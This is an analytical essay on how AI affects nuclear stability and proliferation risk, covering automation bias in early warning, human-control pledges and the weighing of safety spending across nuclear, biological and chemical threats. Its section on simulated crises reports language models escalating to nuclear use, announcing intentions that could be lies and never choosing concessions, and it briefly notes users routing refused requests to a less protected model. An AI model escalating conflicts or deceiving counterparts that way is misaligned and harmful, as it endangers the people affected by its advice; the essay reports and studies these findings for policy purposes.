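When a satellite or radar detects a possible missile launch, operators judge whether it is real and brief the country's leader, who decides how to respond. An intercontinental missile can arrive in less than 30 minutes. Between neighbours such as India and Pakistan there is less time, and hypersonic weapons could cut it to as little as three minutes, according to a summary by RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando.

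AI could speed up each step by sorting the sensor data, rating how likely an attack is and drawing up possible responses. The danger is that people stop checking its work because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice over one's own judgement, particularly under stress. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, also worries that commanders will choose from the options the software lists and overlook better ones.

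Early-warning systems have raised false alarms before. On 5 October 1960, a US radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty after its signals bounced off the Moon. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because a real first strike would have involved many more. Software that only classified launches would not have checked the alarm against what a first strike would look like, and an officer who had learned to trust the software might not have either.

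These cases also support the use of AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to determine whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Agahi accepts that a system may be good at detecting launches but lack the political context to determine whether one is a threat.

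The net effect depends on how many false alarms occur and how people respond to them:

**Expected mistaken launches = number of false alarms × chance that people act on one.**

Suppose a country has ten serious false alarms in a decade and a 0.1 percent chance of launching in response to each. It can expect 0.01 mistaken launches over the decade. If AI cuts the alarms to two, but people trust the better system so much that the chance of launching rises to 1 percent per alarm, the expected number doubles to 0.02. This is hard to prevent just by training people, because they have good reason to trust a system that is usually right.

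### Weapons that no longer seem safe

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by being able to strike back, so several states keep some of their weapons on submarines or mobile launchers that an enemy can't easily find. AI could make these easier to track by combining satellite images with data from radar and underwater sensors. A state might then fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and feel pressure to use them first in a crisis. Its rival, knowing this, would have a reason to strike even sooner.

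*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, warns that a state in this position might adopt a policy of launching on warning, before any warhead has landed, which would make a false alarm much more dangerous. It adds that AI-enabled conventional weapons could threaten nuclear command systems, giving even states without nuclear weapons a way to disrupt them.

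An attacker would still need to find almost everything. Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers and an enemy has the same independent chance of destroying each one:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

Even at 90 percent, two launchers would survive on average, and each might destroy a city. That should discourage most attackers. But the launchers' owner doesn't know the enemy's true chance, and may act on a pessimistic guess long before a successful first strike is possible.

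AI can also help a country hide its nuclear forces, for example by planning less predictable movements or better decoys. Better surveillance could reassure a government that its rival is not preparing to attack, and could help inspectors check arms control agreements. The threat to submarines is still distant. Two former US officials in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discuss transparent oceans, where submarines would be easy to detect, as a possible result of future AI.

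### Forged messages and intruders

A forged video might show a leader ordering a nuclear strike. If a rival government believed it, or faced a frightened public that did, it might put its forces on alert. The leader's own government would then see a real alert and respond to it.

Of the ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear war, misleading a government with forgeries has the least evidence behind it. A small-scale example predates modern AI. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read an invented news story about an Israeli nuclear threat and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel said the story was false, and the exchange went no further. AI makes forgeries cheaper and more convincing, but it can also help analysts detect them, and governments can check a video against their own intelligence or telephone the other side.

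A hacker inside a nuclear command system could corrupt warnings or block orders. A hacker who only wanted to spy could also cause a crisis, because the defenders might think the intruder was preparing to disable their weapons. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) notes that the Pentagon plans to link its nuclear and conventional command systems. An attack meant to disrupt conventional forces could then look like the start of a nuclear war. AI may help hackers find flaws faster, and using AI inside a command system gives them another target, since they could tamper with the AI's data.

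Defenders can use the same tools to find the flaws first. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, name cybersecurity as one area where the Pentagon is still bringing AI into nuclear command. They say nuclear uses of AI in general are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

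Researchers can't experiment on real nuclear crises, so they have language models play the leaders in simulated ones. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early study in which five models managed a 14-day crisis by choosing from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to using nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be a lie. For each model, the table shows how many of the 14 sides it played reached each level of escalation.

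| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Strategic nuclear threat or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in GPT-5.2's two cases a random "accident" built into the game escalated an already extreme choice. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not isolate the deadlines' effect.

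*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country making the decision and some of the wording. Eight models answered each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent of responses, depending on the model. They recommended either use or a threat 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States.

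GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the model alone can't explain the difference in nuclear use. Part of the difference arises because Payne's study counted games while the benchmark counted single answers, and a long game offers many chances to escalate. But even a 2 percent chance at each of 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, would lead to nuclear use in only about 28 percent of games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up, because Payne's models faced an opponent who hit back in a contest that always had a winner, while the benchmark's models gave only one piece of advice.

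There are other reasons to doubt that such behaviour would carry over to a real crisis. A model loses nothing if its simulated country is destroyed, and it may be imitating the war games and thrillers in its training data. Neither study had people play the same scenarios for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier US–China simulation in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts. AI companies have since released newer models. Most importantly, governments are more likely to use a model as one adviser among many than to let it decide.

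Inconsistency may be the most important finding about using these models as advisers. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and for 24 percent the model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asked only once could not tell that the advice might change. But more consistent answers would not necessarily be safer, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

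### The roundtable of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks in Washington. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion. The participants did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous overall. They thought it depended on what the AI was used for, and listed eight possible uses: weapons research, monitoring, advice to leaders, war planning, communications, maintenance, managing forces, and directing forces.

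In one assessment, research was among the less risky uses of AI, while decision support could pose extreme risks. This ranking applies to countries that already have nuclear weapons. For the spread of nuclear weapons, research may be the most worrying of these uses because it includes simulation.

The participants' most consistent concern was speed. One panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk and leaders time to reconsider. Many military uses of AI aim to remove that delay. Participants also found that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave in them. Models can be excellent at one task and unexpectedly poor at another, so the participants wanted to test the people and the software together. The account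 reports a discussion and doesn't include how many people held each view, but it is a useful corrective to studies that treat "AI and nuclear weapons" as one problem.

### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

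| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Reaffirmed in May 2026 that it will keep a human "in the loop" in all cases |
| Russia | Said in its 2026 report to the NPT conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" |
| China | Affirmed human control with the United States in 2024; wants all relevant weapons systems under human control |
| Britain | Promised in 2022 to keep human political control at all times |
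| France | Made a joint commitment with Britain and the United States in 2022 and cited it again in 2026 |
| India | Said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions will remain under human control |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

The best-known promise came in November 2024, when presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was a notable step for China. About 60 countries had endorsed a similar pledge at a summit in Seoul earlier that autumn, but China had not signed it, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.

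The two presidents did not define what human control would require. A human "in the loop" must authorise an attack, whereas one "on the loop" can only stop it. Even under the stricter version, a president could personally give the order after reading an AI summary that is wrong. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* argues that leaders must at least know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge them, and have the time and authority to ignore them.

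Governments have made little progress on such details. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to adopt policies that keep AI-assisted command systems under human control. It passed by 118 votes to nine, and the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. Four of these six had already accepted the principle of human control, so they may have objected more to outside pressure than to the principle itself.

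The latest promise is broader but less formal. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China's state news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither side has explained how it would work.

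Some states may also see an advantage in giving up control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Payne describes their earlier experiments, which suggest that people find a threat more believable when an automated system would carry it out, because nobody can back down. That inability to back down would also make a mistake harder to stop.

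### Instability or proliferation?

Kimball and the Future of Life Institute argue that AI's nuclear danger comes mainly from instability. Allison and Herzog use a model of secret programmes to make the fullest case for worrying about proliferation, but they don't show that proliferation is the larger danger. An AI model could also stay below every AI company's CBRN threshold and still give bad advice to a general in a crisis.

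In the near term, instability is probably a greater nuclear danger from AI than proliferation. The weapons already exist, so nothing limits this risk the way the need for fissile material limits proliferation, and armed forces are already adopting AI. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress that AI was now "integral" to his command's work, mainly for analysing data. But this argument relies on plausible mechanisms and simulations. Nobody has measured AI's effect on the chance of war, and AI could reduce that chance by improving warning.

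The two dangers also make each other worse. Suppose there are five pairs of nuclear-armed rivals, each with a 0.1 percent chance of nuclear war a year, or about 0.5 percent in total. A new nuclear state with two nuclear-armed rivals would raise the total to about 0.7 percent. If AI instead raised the risk for each existing pair by half, the total would be about 0.75 percent. Both changes together would raise it to about 1.05 percent. That is an increase of 0.55 percentage points, compared with 0.45 if their separate effects were simply added, because AI would also raise the risk for the new pairs.

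A new nuclear state might be riskier than an established one. Its arsenal would be small and easier to destroy in a first strike, its warning systems would be untested, and its rivals might be only minutes away by missile. Some scholars, most famously Kenneth Waltz, have argued the opposite, that nuclear weapons prevent wars by making their owners cautious. Their argument depends on each side believing that its weapons would survive an attack, a belief that AI surveillance could undermine.

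Instability can also encourage proliferation. A government that sees its nuclear-armed neighbours moving closer to war, or doubts that an ally would risk war to defend it, has more reason to want its own bomb. But if AI made small arsenals easy to find and destroy, a first bomb would offer less protection, and some governments might decide it was not worth building.

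## Deciding where safety and policy effort should go

People often treat a ranking of AI's dangers as a guide to where money should go. But the largest risk need not get the next dollar, because what counts is how much harm one more unit of effort would prevent:

**Benefit of extra effort = expected harm × share of that harm the extra effort removes.**

Suppose biological attacks cause 10,000 expected deaths a year and new nuclear weapons cause 500, and another $10 million could remove either 0.1 percent of the biological harm or 5 percent of the nuclear harm. The money would prevent 10 deaths if spent on the biological threat and 25 if spent on the nuclear one. These numbers are made up, but the share of harm that the same money removes can easily vary that much, because effort makes less difference to some problems than to others. Additional money also tends to achieve less where others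 are already working, since the first people to work on a problem usually take the cheapest and most effective measures.

The formula counts all expected harm, including the part that would exist without AI. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop an attacker who never used a chatbot, and the lives saved would count just as much. Estimates of AI's contribution help people notice which risks are growing, but a measure can be worth the effort even against a weapon that AI hardly makes easier to build.

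### Comparing an epidemic with a secret bomb programme

Published estimates allow a rough comparison, though only as an illustration. In the epidemic survey, the median expert's yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent if AI matched top virologists on a test. Those 1.2 percentage points add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. In the model of secret nuclear programmes by Allison and Herzog, the expected number of undetected attempts rises from 0.17 to 0.26 a decade if AI progresses at a medium pace instead of a slow one, which adds 0.009 a year. The two increases do equal harm when each undetected attempt carries this many expected deaths:

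**Break-even = 1,200 ÷ 0.009 ≈ 133,000 deaths per undetected attempt.**

The added nuclear harm would match the biological figure if each undetected attempt to build a weapon had a 13 percent chance of leading to a nuclear attack that kills a million people, or a 1.3 percent chance of leading to a war that kills 10 million. Either probability must include both the chance that the state succeeds in building the weapon and the chance that it then uses it. In an earlier example, a new nuclear state had a 1 percent chance of ever using its arsenal and killing 2 million people. Even if every undetected attempt succeeded technically, that would mean 20,000 expected deaths per attempt and about 180 added deaths a year, less than a sixth of the biological figure.

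Using other published inputs changes the break-even point a lot. The last column of the table uses Allison and Herzog's most dangerous case, in which AI progresses fast and states become bolder as detection falls behind. In that case, the expected number of undetected attempts is 1.44 a decade, 0.127 a year more than in the slow case.

| Estimate for biology | Added deaths a year | Break-even with medium AI progress | Break-even with fast progress and bolder states |
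|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters, if a new laboratory trial found fivefold uplift | 400 | 44,000 | 3,100 |
| Epidemic survey, 100,000 deaths per epidemic | 1,200 | 133,000 | 9,400 |
| Reviewers of Righetti's model | 6,000 | 667,000 | 47,000 |
| Righetti's own estimate | 12,000 | 1.3 million | 94,000 |
| Epidemic survey, 2.5 million deaths per epidemic | 30,000 | 3.3 million | 236,000 |

Assuming 20,000 expected deaths per undetected attempt, the biological increase is larger in every row if AI progresses at the medium pace. If AI progresses fast and states become bolder, the nuclear increase is larger in the first two rows. Someone who believes the lowest biological estimate and the highest nuclear one would therefore rank nuclear above biological, the reverse of the usual order, and the published numbers are too uncertain to rule out that combination.

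The first row comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 77 forecasters about the 2025 laboratory trial. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak was 0.3 percent if AI gave novices no advantage, and 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. They did not expect such a result, and even for 2030 their median forecast was that 11 percent of novices with AI would succeed. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the real trial's result, the median risk estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The row is approximate because the question covered accidents as well as attacks, and counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage even if they killed fewer than 100,000 people.

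The last two rows differ from the second mainly because of the assumed death toll of an epidemic. The survey question covered epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, while Righetti uses a central figure of 2.5 million deaths.

### How much of the harm effort can remove

The second half of the formula is how much safeguards could reduce the risk, which the experts in the epidemic survey also estimated for biology. They put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent in a future where AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept their models' weights private and blocked jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), and governments required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts thought such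 measures could nearly cancel the increase from AI. The drop of 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year.

The nearest equivalent for nuclear weapons is the large investment in detection in Allison and Herzog's model. At the medium pace of AI progress, that investment cuts the expected number of undetected attempts from 0.26 to 0.13 a decade, or 0.013 fewer a year. At 20,000 deaths per attempt, that prevents 260 deaths a year. The break-even point is about 65,000 deaths per attempt, half of what it was when the comparison covered only the danger that AI adds. It is lower because better detection also catches programmes that would have gone undetected even if AI had progressed slowly.

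Taking cost into account could reverse the order. Suppose, with invented prices, that the biological measures cost $1 billion a year and the detection programme $200 million. The biological measures would prevent 0.85 deaths per $1 million and the detection programme 1.3, so detection would be the better buy even though it prevents fewer deaths in total. If the two cost the same, the biological measures would prevent more than three times as many deaths.

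The exact ratio is not very reliable, because experts guessed the effect of the biological measures and the effect of the detection programme follows from Allison and Herzog's assumptions. They describe the programme's cost as modest compared with the losses it would avert, but do not include cost in their model. Both figures are also averages over a whole package, so the next dollar might do much more than the average if it closes an obvious gap, or much less if others have already done the easy work.

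Detection may not be the best nuclear investment. In the case with fast AI progress and bolder states, investing in detection lowers the expected number of undetected attempts from 1.44 to 0.90 a decade. Halving the extra temptation states feel when detection falls behind would lower it to about 0.92. Allison and Herzog suggest reducing that temptation with security assurances tailored to individual states, since a government that trusts an ally's protection has less reason to build a bomb. They also recommend raising the minimum chance of detection, for example through wider environmental sampling. In their tests, raising it from 5 to 25 percent cut the expected number of undetected attempts by about a fifth.

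### Who can pull which lever

The best use of money also depends on who is spending it. An AI company can change its models quickly but cannot send inspectors into Iran. A health ministry has little influence over what a chatbot answers, but it can stockpile vaccines.

| Weapon | Lever | Who can pull it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Model safeguards | AI companies, and governments that regulate them | Users can move to a less protected model |
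| Biological | DNA synthesis screening | Governments and suppliers | One careless supplier can undo much of the benefit |
| Biological | Pandemic defences | Health ministries, vaccine makers and donors | They act only after people have fallen ill |
| Chemical | Precursor controls | Governments and the chemical industry | Many chemicals have ordinary uses |
| Nuclear | IAEA safeguards | Member governments | Inspectors need access |
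| Nuclear | Facility security | Governments and site operators | Insiders |
| Nuclear | Detection technology | Governments, the IAEA and technology companies | Few confirmed secret sites to learn from |

Model safeguards are the quickest of these to deploy, but their benefit depends on what other companies do. One of the groups that Anthropic caught using Claude for virus research sent the refused requests to another company's model. If nine out of ten capable models refuse a request and a determined user can easily find the tenth, the nine refusals prevent much less than 90 percent of the harm that ten would. Spending money to bring the weakest models up to standard may therefore prevent more harm than spending it to improve the strongest safeguards further.

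DNA screening has the same problem of weak links, and law could fix much of it. The Belfer Center at Harvard calls screening a major gap because existing US frameworks improve it for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier. Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI, and other leaders have called for national standards. Companies that already screen would have to change little, and the others could no longer win customers by skipping the checks. National standards look cheap and unfinished compared with most measures on the list, which makes them a good candidate for the next dollar of funding. They would do nothing about agents that an attacker can obtain without ordering DNA.

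Pandemic defences cost far more but protect against more threats. Bajema and Zarka recommend stronger public health systems partly because these systems help whatever the source of an outbreak. If better preparation cut deaths in every epidemic by 10 percent, it would prevent about 1,400 of the 14,000 expected deaths a year in Righetti's scenario with AI, and save lives in natural pandemics and laboratory accidents. The Belfer Center considers outbreak detection too reactive, since health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. When cases double every few days, a warning one week earlier could matter more than a better treatment that arrives months later.

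Extra effort on chemical weapons would save fewer lives per attack prevented, because a severe attack might kill thousands of people rather than millions, but such attacks have been far more common. Many countries already control precursor chemicals, which also makes conventional bombs harder to build because some ingredients of explosives are ordinary chemicals. The cheapest improvement may be to help suppliers recognise suspicious orders, including those that a buyer has used an AI model to disguise as routine.

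For nuclear weapons, facility security is aimed mainly at thieves, IAEA safeguards at states that divert or secretly produce material, and detection technology at hidden programmes. Better satellites, for example, would not stop a bribed employee from helping thieves. A funder worried about AI and nuclear weapons therefore has to decide which actor to worry about before choosing among these measures.

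### What others already spend

Judged by the budgets of the treaty bodies, biology looks badly neglected, since the Biological Weapons Convention has only about $2 million a year.

National governments evidently spend heavily on both nuclear and biological dangers, and the difference between the two is much smaller than the treaty budgets imply. For fiscal year 2024, the US Congress provided about $2.6 billion for the National Nuclear Security Administration's non-proliferation work and about $1.8 billion for the two main federal programmes that develop and buy medical countermeasures. Some of the nuclear money also pays for disposing of old plutonium, and some of the medical money pays for defences against chemical and radiological attack and pandemic influenza.

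Private donors provide a small share of total funding, so a single donor's decision can matter a great deal. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear security, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Replacing some of that money might do more good than adding the same amount to a larger stream of funding. AI companies contribute mainly staff time, computing power and access to their models, which outsiders can't easily price. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) report in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that some companies have begun hiring people to think about the security effects of their best models, but that many employers are competing for few qualified people. If so, paying to train more specialists could do more good than paying existing ones to run another test.

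More money also does little where the obstacle is a lack of agreement between governments. Doubling the Biological Weapons Convention's $2 million budget would pay for four more staff, but it would not give them the right to inspect a laboratory. Doubling the IAEA's inspection budget would not reopen Iran's bombed sites to inspectors either. A few diplomats might achieve more on both problems than a large programme.

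### Where analysts would put the effort

One view is that biology should come first. 80,000 Hours writes that bioweapons are the new destructive technology it is most concerned about, because pathogens can infect, multiply and spread, often before anyone notices. Most of the estimates in the table support this view, as does the lack of an inspectorate for biological weapons. Even so, some biological projects deserve funding more than others. AI companies already test heavily whether their models help novices, so neglect is a reason to fund screening, early warning and trials in real laboratories over another set of virology questions.

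Bajema and Zarka take a more balanced view, although they do not call for splitting effort equally among the three weapons. Their study for the Pentagon ends with eight recommendations. One is for public health, another for guardrails on AI in countries' nuclear weapons systems, and a third for nuclear safeguards and export controls. The other five could help against all three weapons: training for diplomats, cooperation between sectors, regular tests of many models, AI tools for monitoring, and research into technical fixes such as software that spots suspicious purchases. They do not rank the eight or estimate their costs, so the list gives little help to a government that can fund only half of them.

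In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a RAND commentary published in *Time* on 12 February 2026, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson argue that AI companies and their advisers concentrate too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little on states, terrorist groups, chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person. Making sarin takes different steps from making a virus, so a test about viruses can't replace a test about sarin.

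Another argument for monitoring chemical and explosive threats is that someone who asks an AI model about such an attack today may be preparing for a biological one later. A company that monitors only for pandemic threats would miss this warning. The argument is plausible, since Aum Shinrikyo worked on several kinds of weapon at once, but most people who plan bombings never try anything else. The value of the warning depends on how many of them go on to attempt a biological attack, and on how many innocent users the company would have to investigate to find them.

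Hersman and Nelson call for a "fundamental rebalancing" towards more probable threats. But a more probable attack deserves extra effort only if that effort prevents more harm, and one epidemic could kill more people than decades of chemical attacks. A stronger argument for shifting effort towards chemical weapons is that they have been neglected. So few tests of AI's help with chemical weapons have been published that even a modest trial could teach governments a lot, whereas another virology benchmark would probably confirm what they already know. Hersman and Nelson open with a 2023 demonstration in which the former weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande brought sealed test tubes to a White House office building. He said they held the ingredients for a pandemic and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration got officials' attention but did not measure how much AI would help an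 attacker.

The "security gap" in the title of Hersman and Nelson's commentary is weak evidence that nuclear proliferation needs more money, though people sometimes cite the commentary to support more nuclear spending. It mentions companies' promises on nuclear weapons, but its examples of neglected threats are chemical, explosive and non-contagious. Its proposed remedy could still help with nuclear weapons. Hersman and Nelson want partnerships in which people with security clearances combine governments' secret intelligence with companies' knowledge of their models and users. Testing AI models for nuclear risks is so hard mainly because too few people have both.

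### The Asilomar meeting

A fourth group wants to govern nuclear and biological risks from AI together. On 8 and 9 April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts to Asilomar, the California conference centre where biologists met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Participants came from universities, think tanks, governments, US national laboratories and AI companies.

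In June the organisers published seven principles, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. In short, they are:

- AI must protect human survival and never weaken the barriers to using nuclear or biological weapons.
- People must keep meaningful control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, with the ability to review and override what AI advises.
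- Governance of AI must strengthen non-proliferation and strategic stability.
- AI developers must assess dangerous capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.
- Anyone who uses AI for monitoring and verification must keep it explainable, protect privacy and stop it from helping cheats evade detection.
- Governance must include countries around the world and share AI's benefits.
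- AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons, or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The conference secretariat adopted the principles after the discussions, and they are not binding. They don't say how much effort should go to each weapon and leave out chemical weapons almost entirely. Two details do bear on spending, however. Berke and colleagues recommend combining restrictions on access to dangerous capabilities with efforts to reduce the incentives to acquire them. This agrees with the finding from Allison and Herzog's model that calming states' fears can do as much as a large investment in detection. Berke and colleagues also want proof that a new surveillance or command system makes nuclear use less likely before anyone deploys it. Armed forces would have to bear the cost of meeting this demanding standard.

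Herzog and colleagues accept that AI affects nuclear and biological threats differently, but argue that the two share governance problems. AI companies are often the first to see a new capability, while weapons experts are needed to judge whether it creates a real danger. They therefore want a standing forum where both groups decide together which capabilities need closer study or limits. Sharing one forum could also save money, since some tools could serve more than one treaty. Examples include tools that combine satellite images with purchasing records, or that build a digital copy of a plant so inspectors can prepare their questions.

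In their July article, Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn against letting the "bomb in a cave" dominate the discussion. This is the fear that AI could help terrorists, or a state with little technical skill, get round the material and organisational obstacles to a weapon. They consider the fear legitimate, especially in biology, but expect many of the risks to come from advanced states overcoming the last obstacles to a weapon, nuclear powers designing better warheads, or leaders who misread a crisis while relying on AI. Existing treaties will not address these risks quickly. At the 2026 NPT review conference, negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft document before the talks failed.

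A joint forum is more useful for setting rules than for dividing money. It could even hide the need to choose between the two dangers, because a group that treats both as urgent has little reason to say which should wait. Shaw, Herzog and Potter report that several leading AI companies and several states have endorsed the need for a continuing process, but they admit that it must reach people who are not already convinced. A second conference is due in April 2027, in partnership with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab.

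Some nuclear spending could reduce the risk of catastrophe whether or not AI helps anyone new acquire nuclear weapons. In Open Nuclear Network's 2024 survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median expert thought that a communication network linking all nuclear-armed states and secure against cyberattack could cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25 percent. The median forecaster said 15 percent. Since experts put the risk of 10 million or more deaths at about 0.25 percent a year, a 25 percent cut would prevent at least 6,250 expected deaths a year. Using the forecasters' figures, which put the risk lower, the network would prevent about 750, which is still close to the 850 from the biological measures.

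### Cheap nuclear safeguards for a low risk

A low ranking for nuclear proliferation is a reason to limit spending on it, but some protections cost so little that they make sense even if they rarely matter.

The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the US government is one example. Righetti values 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that rate, the 180 nuclear deaths a year in the first comparison would represent a loss of about $1.5 billion a year. If every leading AI company ran a similar classifier, at a total cost of $5 million a year (an invented price), the classifiers would pay for themselves by preventing 1/300 of the harm. If the true risk were a tenth as large, they would have to prevent 1/30.

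Each additional company could add such a classifier with little effort or expense, because the government's list of warning signs already exists. Most users would notice no difference, since few people have an ordinary reason to ask for the details it blocks. But it would waste the time of some students and reactor engineers, which is a real drawback. Reviewing flagged conversations in groups, as Anthropic does, should reduce this problem.

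A more serious objection is that a classifier may stop the wrong people. A novice who asks a chatbot how to build a bomb almost certainly has no fissile material, so refusing the request prevents very little harm. Engineers in a latent state could run a model on their own computers, where the company couldn't see their work. If, for these reasons, the classifier removed far less than one-thirtieth of the harm, the $5 million would be better spent on guards or inspectors. However, scientists in state-supported biology programmes have gone to some trouble to use Claude. Nuclear engineers might too, and their requests could give governments an early warning.

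The same reasoning supports keeping inspections strong in countries that nobody suspects. The IAEA's cameras, seals and trained inspectors are already in place, and keeping them there costs far less than rebuilding the system after a state has shut it out. If governments wait for proof that AI has made proliferation easier, that proof will probably come from a weapons programme that is already well advanced.
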